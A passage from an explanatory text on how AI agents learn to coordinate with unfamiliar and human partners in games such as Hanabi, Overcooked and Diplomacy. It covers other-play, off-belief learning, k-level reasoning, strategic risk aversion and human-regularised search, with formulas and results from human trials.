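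Recognising a partner is much easier when the agent already has a correct description of them. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) used four simulated Overcooked cooks. One played optimally, one acted at random, and two played optimally apart from a fixed habit of where they stood. Agents using Bayes' rule correctly identified which cook they were playing with. A person may fit none of an agent's descriptions, or fit one early in the game and another later.

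Boltzmann rationality also does not describe learning, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lets the person's estimates of value approach the true values over time. The estimates' total error over $T$ steps must grow more slowly than $T$, so the average error shrinks towards zero. This model can represent a novice who gets better at cooking, but not a person who changes strategy in response to the agent's actions.

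The BPD cannot represent such a person either, because its simulated partners respond only to the current state and never revise their policies. In the toy kitchen, an agent that has seen ten onions in a row would need to see nine dishes before it again assigned the two habits equal probability. A real cook might have switched to dishes for good after noticing that the agent always brought the onions. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the people in their study adapted similarly to the self-play agents. Training only with partners who never learn also gives an agent little incentive to make its own habits easy for a person to learn.

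## How does an agent cooperate without assuming shared conventions?

Researchers can keep conventions out of training to different degrees. Other-play blocks only the conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, such as a secret meaning for the colour green. Off-belief learning starts with a stricter rule, that the agent infers nothing from its partner's choices, and then relaxes it in steps. Both methods still assume the partner will play well from now on. A newer restriction, strategic risk aversion, instead limits how much the agent relies on its partner playing well.

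### Other-play and the conventions it misses

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Hanabi's rules treat all five colours alike, so swapping green and red throughout is a symmetry. Swapping the 1s and the 5s is not, because every stack starts at 1. Let $\Phi$ be the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ the partner's policy after the relabelling $\phi$. Other-play looks for the policy with the highest average score over random relabellings of the partner:

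$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

In the lever game, a relabelling can shuffle the nine 1-point levers but must leave the 0.9-point lever in place. Pulling one particular 1-point lever therefore scores only 0.11 on this objective, while pulling the 0.9-point lever scores 0.9. Other-play selects the 0.9-point lever, which ordinary self-play misses.

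In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues give each player a separate random shuffle of the colours for every training game. One player's green hint may reach the partner as a red hint, with the cards recoloured to match. The hint still points out the right cards, but a private rule such as "green means discard your first card" stops working. With this change, the average cross-play score of their twelve agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32.

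Having the agents also predict whether each of their cards was playable, discardable or neither for certain was simpler than shuffling and helped about as much. The cross-play score reached 17.65 with the prediction task alone and 22.07 with both. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encourages agents to act on facts about the cards, which are the same in every training run.

Other-play cannot remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One of the shuffled agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play their fifth card. A more ordinary example is whether to hint at a playable card by colour or by rank. Most other-play agents settle on rank, but one of the original twelve settled on colour. In later tests by Hu and colleagues, other-play agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that hints by rank and 4.05 with one that hints by colour.

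Treutlein and colleagues prove that better training would not always solve this problem, because the other-play objective can have several best policies that fail when paired with one another. The original proof that other-play was optimal assumed there was only one best policy. They suggest that the existence of several may explain why the shuffled agents scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than with their own copies. They propose a shared tie-breaking rule that picks the same policy in every run, and they prove it is optimal for their formal version of the problem.

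They then argue against their own remedy, because designers who agree on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule have agreed on a convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. They propose a stricter test in which designers share only the general idea of an algorithm, not code, settings or random seeds. Even then, the designers would share more than an agent shares with a human partner in a card game.

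### Reading the past one way and planning the future another

Conventions arise because the meaning of a hint depends on when the partner would give it, which in turn depends on how the partner expects the player to read it. Self-play trains the giving and reading of hints together until they match, and many different matching pairs score equally well. In off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues remove this circular dependence by fixing in advance how the agent interprets past actions.

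Player $i$'s history $\tau^i$ is everything that player has seen and done, and $\tau$ is the full history, including the hidden cards. The player's belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi}(\tau\mid\tau^i)$ is the probability of each full history, given $\tau^i$ and assuming that everyone has followed policy $\pi$. Two players who have seen the same events can hold different beliefs if they assume different policies.

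Suppose a partner hints that a card is green, and the visible cards leave two equally likely possibilities, a playable 2 and an unplayable 4. If the partner gives this hint 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it is not, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 2 to 90%. A partner who moves at random gives the hint equally often in both cases, so the probability stays at 50% and the player learns only the card's colour.

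Off-belief learning uses a fixed policy $\pi_0$ to interpret past actions and learns a new policy $\pi_1$ for future ones. The value of a position to player $i$ is

$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\sum_{\tau}\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)\,V^{\pi_1}(\tau).$$

The counterfactual value is the average return the team would get from then on if everyone followed $\pi_1$. The average covers every full history that fits what the player has seen, with each history weighted by its probability if everyone had been following $\pi_0$. The value is called counterfactual because the players have not really been following $\pi_0$.

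The same reasoning gives a value $Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)$ to each action $a$. The new policy then chooses among actions with probabilities

$$\pi_1(a\mid\tau^i)=\frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a'\mid\tau^i)/T\right)},$$

where a smaller temperature $T$ puts more weight on the best action. This is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1/T$, but here it defines how the agent plays and does not describe anyone's mistakes.

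Hu and colleagues prove that each choice of $\pi_0$ and $T>0$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, $\pi_0$ determines what the player believes, so each action has one value and the formula gives one set of probabilities. The same argument then applies to the turn before it, and so on back to the start. This argument doesn't work for self-play, because beliefs on the last turn depend on how the players act on earlier turns, which the proof hasn't yet determined.

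Two designers who start with the same $\pi_0$ and $T$ should therefore arrive at the same policy without exchanging anything else. In theory, their agents score as well together as each would with a copy of itself, and neither designer has to list the game's symmetries.

By a second theorem, if $\pi_0$ ignores private information, for example by choosing every move at random, then $\pi_1$ becomes an optimal grounded policy as $T$ approaches zero. With such a $\pi_0$, the probability of the partner's past choices is the same for every possible hidden hand, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves only the literal content of the observations.

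A grounded team still has good reason to give hints. The agent treats past hints as randomly chosen, but it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts it reveals from now on. If the agent tells its partner that a card is green and later that the card is a 2, it can count on the partner to play the card once a green 2 fits.

### The cat-or-dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob can't. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, end the game for 1 point, or remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which loses the team 5 points. If the game continues, Bob can opt out for 0.5 points or guess the pet, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

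A pair trained through self-play learns a code, such as "light on means dog", and scores 10 every time, but other pairs learn the opposite code. When the researchers matched Alices and Bobs from ten separate runs, about half of the matches scored 10 and the rest scored −10. The average score was therefore about zero, less than the 1 point Alice could have had by ending the game.

Off-belief learning starts with a random policy $\pi_0$. Bob treats the light as random, so a guess is worth $0.5\times10-0.5\times10=0$, and he opts out for 0.5. Using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, while ending the game is worth 1. Removing the barrier is worth more, $10-5=5$, because Bob can then see the pet and guess correctly. Alice removes it, and the team earns 5 points whether or not the two agents come from the same training run. This is half of what a shared code would earn, but the pair doesn't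 risk losing 10.

The result depends on treating the past and the future differently. K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, treats them the same. A level-0 player moves at random, and each higher level plays the best response to the level below. In cognitive hierarchies, a closely related scheme, each level responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Like a grounded agent, a level-1 player in either scheme assumes past moves were random, but it also expects future moves to be random.

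That expectation leads to a poor result in the cat-or-dog game. A Bob who picks at random among his three options earns about 0.17 points on average, even when he can see the pet. Removing the barrier would then net about −4.83, so a level-1 Alice ends the game for 1 point. In cognitive hierarchies, a level-2 Alice might expect a random Bob half the time and a level-1 Bob, who guesses correctly when he can see the pet, the other half. Removing the barrier would then net about 0.08, still less than 1. In the experiment, higher levels of the hierarchy never learned to remove the barrier for a safe 5 points, and switched directly from ending the game to using the light as an arbitrary code.

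### Imagined hands in Hanabi

Hanabi has far too many possible histories to calculate the beliefs exactly, so Hu and colleagues train a neural network to approximate them. The network learns from games in which both players follow $\pi_0$. Given what a player has seen so far, it predicts that player's hidden hand one card at a time, from oldest to newest.

The agent then learns from what the paper calls fictitious transitions. On each turn of a training game:

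1. The agent chooses an action based on what it has really seen.
2. The belief network draws a possible hand for the agent, in proportion to how likely that hand would be if everyone had played by $\pi_0$.
3. The simulator makes a copy of the game with the imagined hand in place of the real one, and carries out the action there.
4. The partner sees the imagined hand and replies using the current version of $\pi_1$.
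5. The agent updates its estimate of the action's value from the rewards in the copy and the estimated value of its own next turn there.

The real game continues separately, with both players following $\pi_1$. The agent therefore practises in positions that good players reach, but it values each action as if the moves that led there had been random.

Two simpler approaches do not work as well. Having both players follow $\pi_0$ up to some turn and $\pi_1$ after it would be correct in principle, but random players almost never reach the positions that matter in a good game. Ordinary self-play agents given the grounded beliefs as extra information would still invent conventions and ignore the information's intended meaning.

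### Loosening the restriction level by level

Hu and colleagues trained their first agent, level 1, with a random $\pi_0$, and it plays much as the theory predicts. Both the colour and the rank are known for more than 60% of the cards it plays. For about another 28%, only the rank is known, and these cards are often playable whatever their colour, such as a 1 at the start of the game. Hinting so literally uses up information tokens. When they run low and the team has lives to spare, the agent sometimes plays a card about which nothing is known, but it stops doing this once only one life remains.

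Level 2 repeats the whole procedure with the level-1 policy as the new $\pi_0$. The level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves came from someone who plays useful cards and shares useful facts, so it can draw conclusions from an action its partner avoided, or from which of two facts the partner mentioned. Level 3 uses level 2 as its $\pi_0$, and level 4 uses level 3.

This reintroduces conventions, but each one develops from sensible play at the level below. For instance, the level-1 agent chooses whether to name a card's colour or rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave its partner with a card they know they can play. The level-2 belief network learns this pattern, so a level-2 agent can infer more from the order of the hints. Later levels strengthen and refine the pattern.

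The theory guarantees that each repetition lowers the expected self-play score by at most $t_{\max}T/e$, where $t_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the game and $e$ is about 2.718. This bound approaches zero as $T$ does. If repetition eventually stops changing the policy, no player can gain more than the same amount by deviating from it.

Hu and colleagues tested four levels and other-play in two-player Hanabi, under the published scoring rule. They paired each agent with copies of itself, separately trained versions of itself, a bot that prefers rank hints, a bot that prefers colour hints, and a behavioural clone of people trained on about 241,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena.

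| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank bot | Colour bot | Human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

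Level 1 of off-belief learning scores nearly 21 points in self-play without any conventions, which indicates how well agents can play Hanabi with literal hints alone. It scores more than 3 points lower than other-play in self-play, but 5 points higher with the human clone. By level 4, off-belief learning matches other-play in self-play and scores almost twice as much as it does with the clone.

Most of the improvement with the clone comes at level 2, which adds about 2.5 points to level 1, while levels 3 and 4 together add only 0.7. With the rank bot, the score falls after level 2, probably because agents at later levels rely on habits that this partner does not share. In a three-player version, the score with the clone also peaked at level 2, at 14.09, and fell to 13.88 at level 4, although cross-play scores kept rising. An agent meant for unfamiliar partners may do best if training stops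 at an early level, but cross-play scores would not show when to stop.

The clone averages 21.01 points when paired with a copy of itself, over 4 points more than with the level-4 agent. Two clones share the habits of Board Game Arena players, and an agent trained with off-belief learning cannot discover the habits that do not follow from sensible literal play. This explanation fits Fukushima and Puphal's finding that agents at every level had failed to learn people's indirect hints.

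### K-level reasoning after a change in training

The cat-or-dog game makes k-level reasoning look hopeless, and the method did badly when researchers first tried it in Hanabi. In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained ten levels one after another, and the best scored 6.87 in cross-play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues found that training the levels in sequence caused much of the poor performance.

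When the researchers trained five levels one at a time, the top level averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the familiar partner and about 20% with the unfamiliar ones. Each level had come to depend on the exact habits of the finished agent below it. Training all the levels at the same time largely removed this dependence. The top level then averaged 23.47 with familiar level-4 partners and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones, and its cross-play score rose from 17.17 to 22.14.

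Simultaneous training helps because each agent's partner keeps changing. The agent meets more varied positions, and it can infer less from any one move because the partner makes that move for different reasons at different stages of training. To check this, the researchers trained belief networks to predict hidden cards from a level-1 agent's games. The networks were less accurate when the games came from many stages of that agent's training than when they all came from the finished agent. A changing partner therefore leads the agent to rely more on the literal content of hints, without anyone restricting it to that content.

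Cui and colleagues then trained another agent as a best response to all the levels together, with most weight on the highest two. It scored 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with a human clone. Level 4 of off-belief learning scored 16.00 with the clone in the same study, but the original off-belief learning paper had reported 16.76, so neither method has a convincing lead with the clone. The k-level agent did better than off-belief learning with the rank bot but worse with the colour bot. K-level training is simpler because it doesn't need a simulator that can restart a game with an imagined hand, but it lacks off-belief learning's guarantee that separate runs should reach the same policy.

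### Where off-belief learning breaks down

The uniqueness theorem applies to games in which players take turns. When players move simultaneously, neither has a past action to interpret, and training on a one-step game reduces to ordinary self-play. This doesn't help two strangers who score only if they pull the same lever. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as separate turns, with neither player seeing the other's move until both have chosen. The player who notionally moves second then assumes that the other moved according to $\pi_0$. This restores a unique answer, but the answer can depend on who goes second.

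Overcooked is harder to fit into this framework because both cooks move at every step and can see the whole kitchen. Off-belief learning limits what an agent infers from moves already made, but an Overcooked agent mainly has to predict the other cook's next move.

The uniqueness theorem also assumes exact beliefs. Each level's belief network learns from games played at that level, but the next level's agent uses it in its own games, which can be quite different. For example, random players quickly lose all their lives, so the first belief network trains on few long games, but the level-1 agent needs it in long games. Even in the cat-or-dog game, separate runs became less alike at higher levels because some situations were so rare that small errors grew.

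In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a harder version of Hanabi. They gave the team two lives instead of three and removed a check that normally rejects imagined hands that contradict what everyone can see. The share of turns on which the ordinary belief network produced a possible hand fell to about 83% while the level-1 agent trained. The researchers chose these conditions to exaggerate the fault, so the figure does not apply to standard Hanabi.

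Training the belief network directly on the next level's games would teach it what those players' moves imply, rather than what $\pi_0$'s moves would have implied. The researchers instead let the next level's agent steer the real game, so that the training data covers the positions that agent reaches. At each turn, the current belief network generates an imagined hand, and $\pi_0$ selects a move as if that hand were real. The result becomes a new training example. With half the training games run this way, the network produced a possible hand on more than 99.5% of turns.

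A related method in the same paper prepares the agent for unfamiliar partners. During training, a partner with a different policy plays one of the seats, while the agent keeps interpreting past moves through the same fixed beliefs. The agent thus experiences the unusual positions a stranger can create without learning that stranger's private conventions. Cui and colleagues describe both procedures as rough approximations.

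Off-belief learning also does not teach an agent to adapt within a game. People often work out a convention as they play and try to make their own discards predictable, but Hu and colleagues note that their method captures neither habit. If a partner gives six colour hints in a row, all for playable cards, the level-1 agent still treats the seventh as random.

Because the level-1 agent ignores why a hint was given, it is also protected from some of its partner's mistakes. If the partner meant to point at the 3s but pointed at the greens by accident, the cards are still green, so the agent draws no false conclusion. At level 2 and above, the agent looks for a purpose behind the hint and may infer one the partner never had. Moving up a level therefore helps the agent use deliberate hints but removes some of its protection from accidental ones.

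No level offers similar protection against future mistakes. The agent expects everyone to follow $\pi_1$ from now on, so after revealing a playable card's colour and rank, it relies on the partner to remember the hint and play the right card. The human clone is a lenient test of that reliance because it always takes its most probable action, so it makes few of the occasional mistakes found in the games it learned from.

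### Strategic risk aversion

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, restrict how much an agent may rely on its partner's future play. Suppose an agent with strategy $x$ expects its partner to use strategy $y$, and let $U(x,y)$ be the agent's expected payoff. A strategically risk-averse agent maximises

$$U_\lambda(x,y)=\inf_{p}\left[U(x,p)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,y)\right].$$

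An imaginary adversary replaces the partner's strategy $y$ with the strategy $p$ that hurts the agent most. The second term penalizes the adversary for moving $p$ away from $y$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The parameter $\lambda>0$ sets how risk-averse the agent is. The adversary must behave like the expected partner when $\lambda$ is close to zero, while a very large $\lambda$ makes the agent prepare for the worst possible partner. The full objective also rewards some randomness in the agent's own play.

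In one of the paper's examples, two players each receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and whoever works loses 0.4 points. If the agent expects its partner to work 90% of the time, shirking earns 0.9 on average and working always earns 0.6, so an ordinary agent shirks. With $\lambda=5$, and leaving out the reward for randomness, the adversary's version of the partner works only about 6% of the time. The risk-adjusted value of shirking falls to about 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the agent does better by working.

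Qu and colleagues call the agent's original behaviour free-riding and argue it is a common reason trained agents fail with new partners. In a training pair, one agent may do all the work while the other learns to do nothing. The pair can score well, but two agents that both learned to do nothing will fail together. For two-player symmetric games with private costs, the researchers prove that sufficiently strong risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which the players' costs differ by more than a chosen amount.

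Caution can also improve the result for the team. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each robot's own effort reduces its individual payoff. Without risk aversion, each supplies on average a third of the force needed, so the object stops short. At one intermediate level of risk aversion, each supplies half and the object reaches the target. As risk aversion increases, the individual payoffs first rise and then fall. The proof that risk aversion raises the shared reward covers only a narrow class of games with this structure.

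Finding the worst partner exactly would be too slow in larger games, so the researchers train a second network, an adversary, alongside each agent. The adversary takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's score, but is penalised for departing from the real partner's current policy. The agent learns by playing with the adversary. The researchers compared this method with independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent learns separately, and gave both methods the same amount of practice.

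The first test was a simplified Overcooked kitchen in which each agent is penalised for its own movements and collisions. Standard training always produced one agent that worked and one that avoided moving, and performance collapsed when two idle agents were paired. The risk-averse agents shared the work, scored higher in training, and did almost as well when they changed partners. In a chasing game, they scored slightly lower with their training partners but did better with unfamiliar teammates and against an unfamiliar runner. Their cross-play scores were also steadier in four-player Hanabi with a reduced deck of three colours and three ranks.

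The researchers also trained pairs of small language models to discuss school mathematics problems. Risk-averse training raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly in all six pairings, with the largest gain from 71.1% to 84.8%. They then paired each trained model with a weaker model that had received no such training. Of these tests, this was the closest to working with a truly incompetent partner. The trained models' own accuracy was higher in all four cases, and the largest increase was from 58.7% to 67.1%.

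The main results compare risk aversion only with standard training, so they do not show how it ranks against other-play, off-belief learning or training with a varied population. Those tests also included no human participants. The kitchen was unusually favourable to the method because its individual penalties gave agents a reason to free-ride. In ordinary Overcooked, the cooks share every reward and are not penalised for moving.

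The penalty on the adversary also limits which partners the agent can prepare for. The divergence is infinite if the adversary uses an action that the expected partner would never take, and very large for actions the partner rarely takes. The adversary therefore incurs a much smaller penalty for imitating occasional slips and reduced effort than for imitating a completely different convention. Risk-averse agents from two training runs can still settle on different levers.

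## How does human data keep a trained agent close to human play?

Grounded play and risk aversion make an agent less dependent on shared conventions, but they don't teach it which conventions people use. The agent can learn those from records of human games. One method is to clone the players and train a best response to the clone, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked. Another is to penalise the agent for choosing moves that people rarely choose. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, combined the two in a Hanabi agent called piKL3, because they expected a best response alone to learn habits that work with the clone but confuse people.

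### How a best response exploits a clone

A clone has to choose an action even in positions that nobody in the dataset reached. Its choices there are arbitrary but consistent, so reinforcement learning can find and exploit them. Suppose people never give the same hint twice in a row, because the second hint wastes a token, and the clone happens to respond to a repeated hint by playing its newest card. The agent can then learn to repeat a hint whenever it wants that card played. A person who receives the repeated hint will look for an ordinary reason for it, and may play a different card or decide that the agent makes no sense. Hu and colleagues warn that people may then abandon their own routines or even quit.

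The problem can also arise without a full private code. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action with the highest estimated value, even if the difference is only a hundredth of a point. The agent will therefore pass over a move that people would recognise for one that gets a slightly better reply from the clone.

The plain best response in this study averaged 23.19 points with the clone it trained with, whereas two copies of the clone averaged 19.72. Hu and colleagues took the agent's high score with a weak partner as a sign that it had overfitted to the clone's flaws. The same agent averaged 16.73 with 56 people of mixed ability. Overfitting can't explain the whole drop, because many of those people were beginners, and the agent averaged 21.21 with experts.

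The clone's scores also differ from those of the people it imitates. It learned from most of a set of about 240,000 unfiltered Board Game Arena games, and its training games averaged 15.88 points. Jacob, Wu and colleagues found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) that the clone scores 19.72 if it always takes its most probable action, but only 8.81 if it samples actions in proportion to their probabilities. The higher-scoring version makes few random slips, so an agent that trains with it gets little practice in recovering from them.

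### Regularised search

Jacob and colleagues introduced piKL to make a clone play better while still playing like people. The method adds search, in which the agent simulates the consequences of its possible actions before it moves. In Hanabi, a belief network proposes possible hands, as in off-belief learning. The simulator tries each legal action $a$ with those hands, lets both players follow the clone until the game ends, and averages the results to estimate the action's value $Q(a)$.

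Ordinary search would take the action with the highest value. Regularised search looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{anc}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{anc}}$ is the anchor policy, here the clone. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Qu and colleagues used to restrain an imaginary adversary, but in piKL it restrains the agent itself. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so $Q(a)-\lambda\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{anc}}(a))$ must be equal for all actions. Rearranging gives

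$$P(a)\propto\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

If the anchor assigns every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1/\lambda$. A human anchor instead assigns higher probability to the actions people tend to take.

Suppose the anchor gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and search estimates their values at 10 and 11 points. The odds of the agent choosing the second action over the first are $0.25\,e^{1/\lambda}$, so it chooses the second with probability 0.22 at $\lambda=10$, 0.40 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.65 at $\lambda=0.5$. The parameter $\lambda$ therefore sets how strongly the anchor restricts the agent. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability of the second action approaches the anchor's 0.2, and as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the agent almost always takes that better action.

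The size of the difference in value also matters. If the usual action were a blunder worth only 1 point, the better action would lead by 10.

| $\lambda$ | Better action leads by 1 point | Better action leads by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.40 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | over 0.99 |

At $\lambda=2$, the agent mostly follows human habit when little is at stake but almost always avoids the blunder. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the reward, so the Diplomacy agents described below, whose scores run from 0 to 1, use values hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

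In fully cooperative games, the agent can simply take the action with the largest $Q(a)+\lambda\ln\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)$. In the example, it then chooses the less usual action if that action's $Q$ value is higher by more than $\lambda\ln 4$, which is about 2.8 points at $\lambda=2$ and 0.14 points at $\lambda=0.1$.

Jacob and colleagues first checked whether the restriction preserves human-like play. In chess, a clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding regularised search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, the figure rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The gains are small, but the same search also made the models much stronger. In Hanabi, the researchers measured how often each version's top choice matched the human move, and how many points two such players scored together:

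| Player | Human moves predicted | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone ($\lambda=0$) | 25.3% | 19.98 |
| piKL, $\lambda=0.5$ | 56.0% | 23.72 |
| piKL, $\lambda=1$ | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| piKL, $\lambda=2$ | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 19.72 |

At $\lambda=10$, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the clone and still scored 21.98. Most of the improvement came from avoiding mistakes, especially those that lost the team its last life. Unrestricted search scored about the same as the clone, partly because each player wrongly assumed that the other followed the clone. A human anchor keeps both players close enough to the clone for that assumption to be roughly right.

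### The three steps of piKL3

piKL3 uses the formula three times, with a different purpose and a different $\lambda$ each time. It starts by building a better model of people than the clone. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games in which both players used regularised search with the clone as anchor. They drew each player's $\lambda$ at random from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, so that some players stayed closer to the clone and others played more strongly. A new network then learned to imitate these games, with the centre of the range as an extra input that sets the skill level. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

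The resulting agents cover less of the range of human skill than "several skill levels" suggests. The weakest, which stays closest to the clone, scored 21.81 when paired with a copy of itself, and the strongest scored 22.66. The weakest agent's score is still about 2 points above the original clone's and almost 6 points above the average human game. This step corrects for the fact that the clone plays worse than good human players do, but it doesn't add careless or confused players.

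The second step trains a best response to this improved model. The training method, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action from the reward that follows plus the value of the agent's next action. Hu and colleagues changed the rule for choosing that next action from the largest $Q(a)$ to the largest

$$Q(a)+\lambda\ln\pi_{\text{BC}}(a),$$

where $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the original behavioural clone. The agent uses the same rule to select its moves. Human data therefore enters twice, since the improved model is the agent's partner and the original clone is its anchor.

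Here $\lambda$ is only 0.1, so the penalty mostly affects choices between actions of nearly equal value. In the earlier example of the repeated hint, suppose the clone would give that hint one time in a million and an ordinary one otherwise. The repeated hint then carries a penalty of about $0.1\times\ln(10^6)$, or 1.4 points. The agent avoids it if it gains less than 1.4 points, but would still use it for a gain of 2 points.

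The partner's skill setting changes at random between training games and stays the same within each one. The agent can therefore learn to work with partners of different skill, but it never trains with one who tires or switches strategy mid-game.

The third step deals with unfamiliar positions during real games. A person may do something that the training partner never did, and the network's response could be arbitrarily bad. Before each move, piKL3 simulates 5,000 possible continuations. If the network favours a card that would lose the team its last life, a few simulated turns reveal the mistake. The anchor in this step is the agent from the second step, not the human clone, and $\lambda$ is 2, so search changes the agent's move only when another move has a much higher value.

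This protects the team more from the agent's mistakes than from its partner's. The simulated partner also imitates the strong players from the first step, so it still acts on a hint that the real partner has forgotten.

### Two trials with people

The first trial measured play between strangers. Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through board game forums, social media and Hanabi groups. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert, in random order and without knowing who the partner was. The experts had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours each. The agents paused before moving so that testers could not identify them by their speed. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

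| Testers | With human expert | With plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

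The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, and the testers rated their own skill. The difference between the two agents is not significant. It totals 25 points over 56 games, and 20 of those points came from the two newcomers. Without the newcomers, the averages would be 17.44 for piKL3 and 17.35 for the plain best response.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that piKL3 outperformed human experts as a partner for this mixed group. However, chance could plausibly account for the 2.64-point gap, which has a standard error of about 1.95 if the two sets of games are treated as independent. Comparing each tester's own games with the two types of partner might give a firmer answer. The experts may also have been at a disadvantage, because experienced players mostly play with people they know and prefer other variants of the game.

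Both agents scored over 5 points more with beginners than the human experts did, although the samples are too small to be sure of this. With expert testers, the human experts did better than the agents. Hu and colleagues suggest that expert players share a few well-known sets of conventions and are scarce in the Board Game Arena data. An agent anchored to an average population tends to suit that population better than a specialised community.

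The second trial compared the agents over more games and with stronger partners. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between piKL3 and the plain best response. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the plain best response (p = 0.097). They achieved the maximum score in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the plain best response (p = 0.058).

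Both results favour piKL3, but neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The same experts played many of the games, so a test that treats every game as independent would overstate the evidence. The experts also had time to learn each agent's habits, so the trial did not measure cooperation between strangers. The agents' policies did not change, so any improvement from one game to the next had to come from the people.

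Even a clear win would not show why piKL3 was better. Its advantage could come from the better human model, the penalty during training or the search during play, all of which the plain best response lacked. Hu and colleagues couldn't collect enough games for ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Search might have helped only by giving piKL3 more computation per move, without any benefit from staying close to human play.

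The trials also don't show whether human data helps, because both agents used it. Hu and colleagues left out methods such as off-belief learning because they score around 16 points with a human clone, while their own two agents score around 23. That comparison favours agents that trained with a clone. Such a score can also overstate how well an agent plays with people, as the drop from 23.19 to 16.73 shows.

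There is little evidence that piKL3's extra components help with suboptimal partners in particular. It had no advantage with beginners or intermediate players, though it may have had one with experts. This pattern would be expected if its main improvement was training with a stronger partner.

### The same idea in Diplomacy

A larger experiment with human-regularised play used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but players need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they can signal cooperation only through their moves.

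*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave simulated players a range of $\lambda$ values, much as in the first step of piKL3. Its agent, Diplodocus, assumes that others may stay close to human play, but uses a low $\lambda$ for its own moves. If the agent's $\lambda$ is zero and everyone else's is very large, the agent learns a best response to a clone, and if everyone's is zero, the method becomes ordinary self-play. Diplodocus falls between these cases, so its simulated partners play recognisably like humans but are less prone to blunders than the clone.

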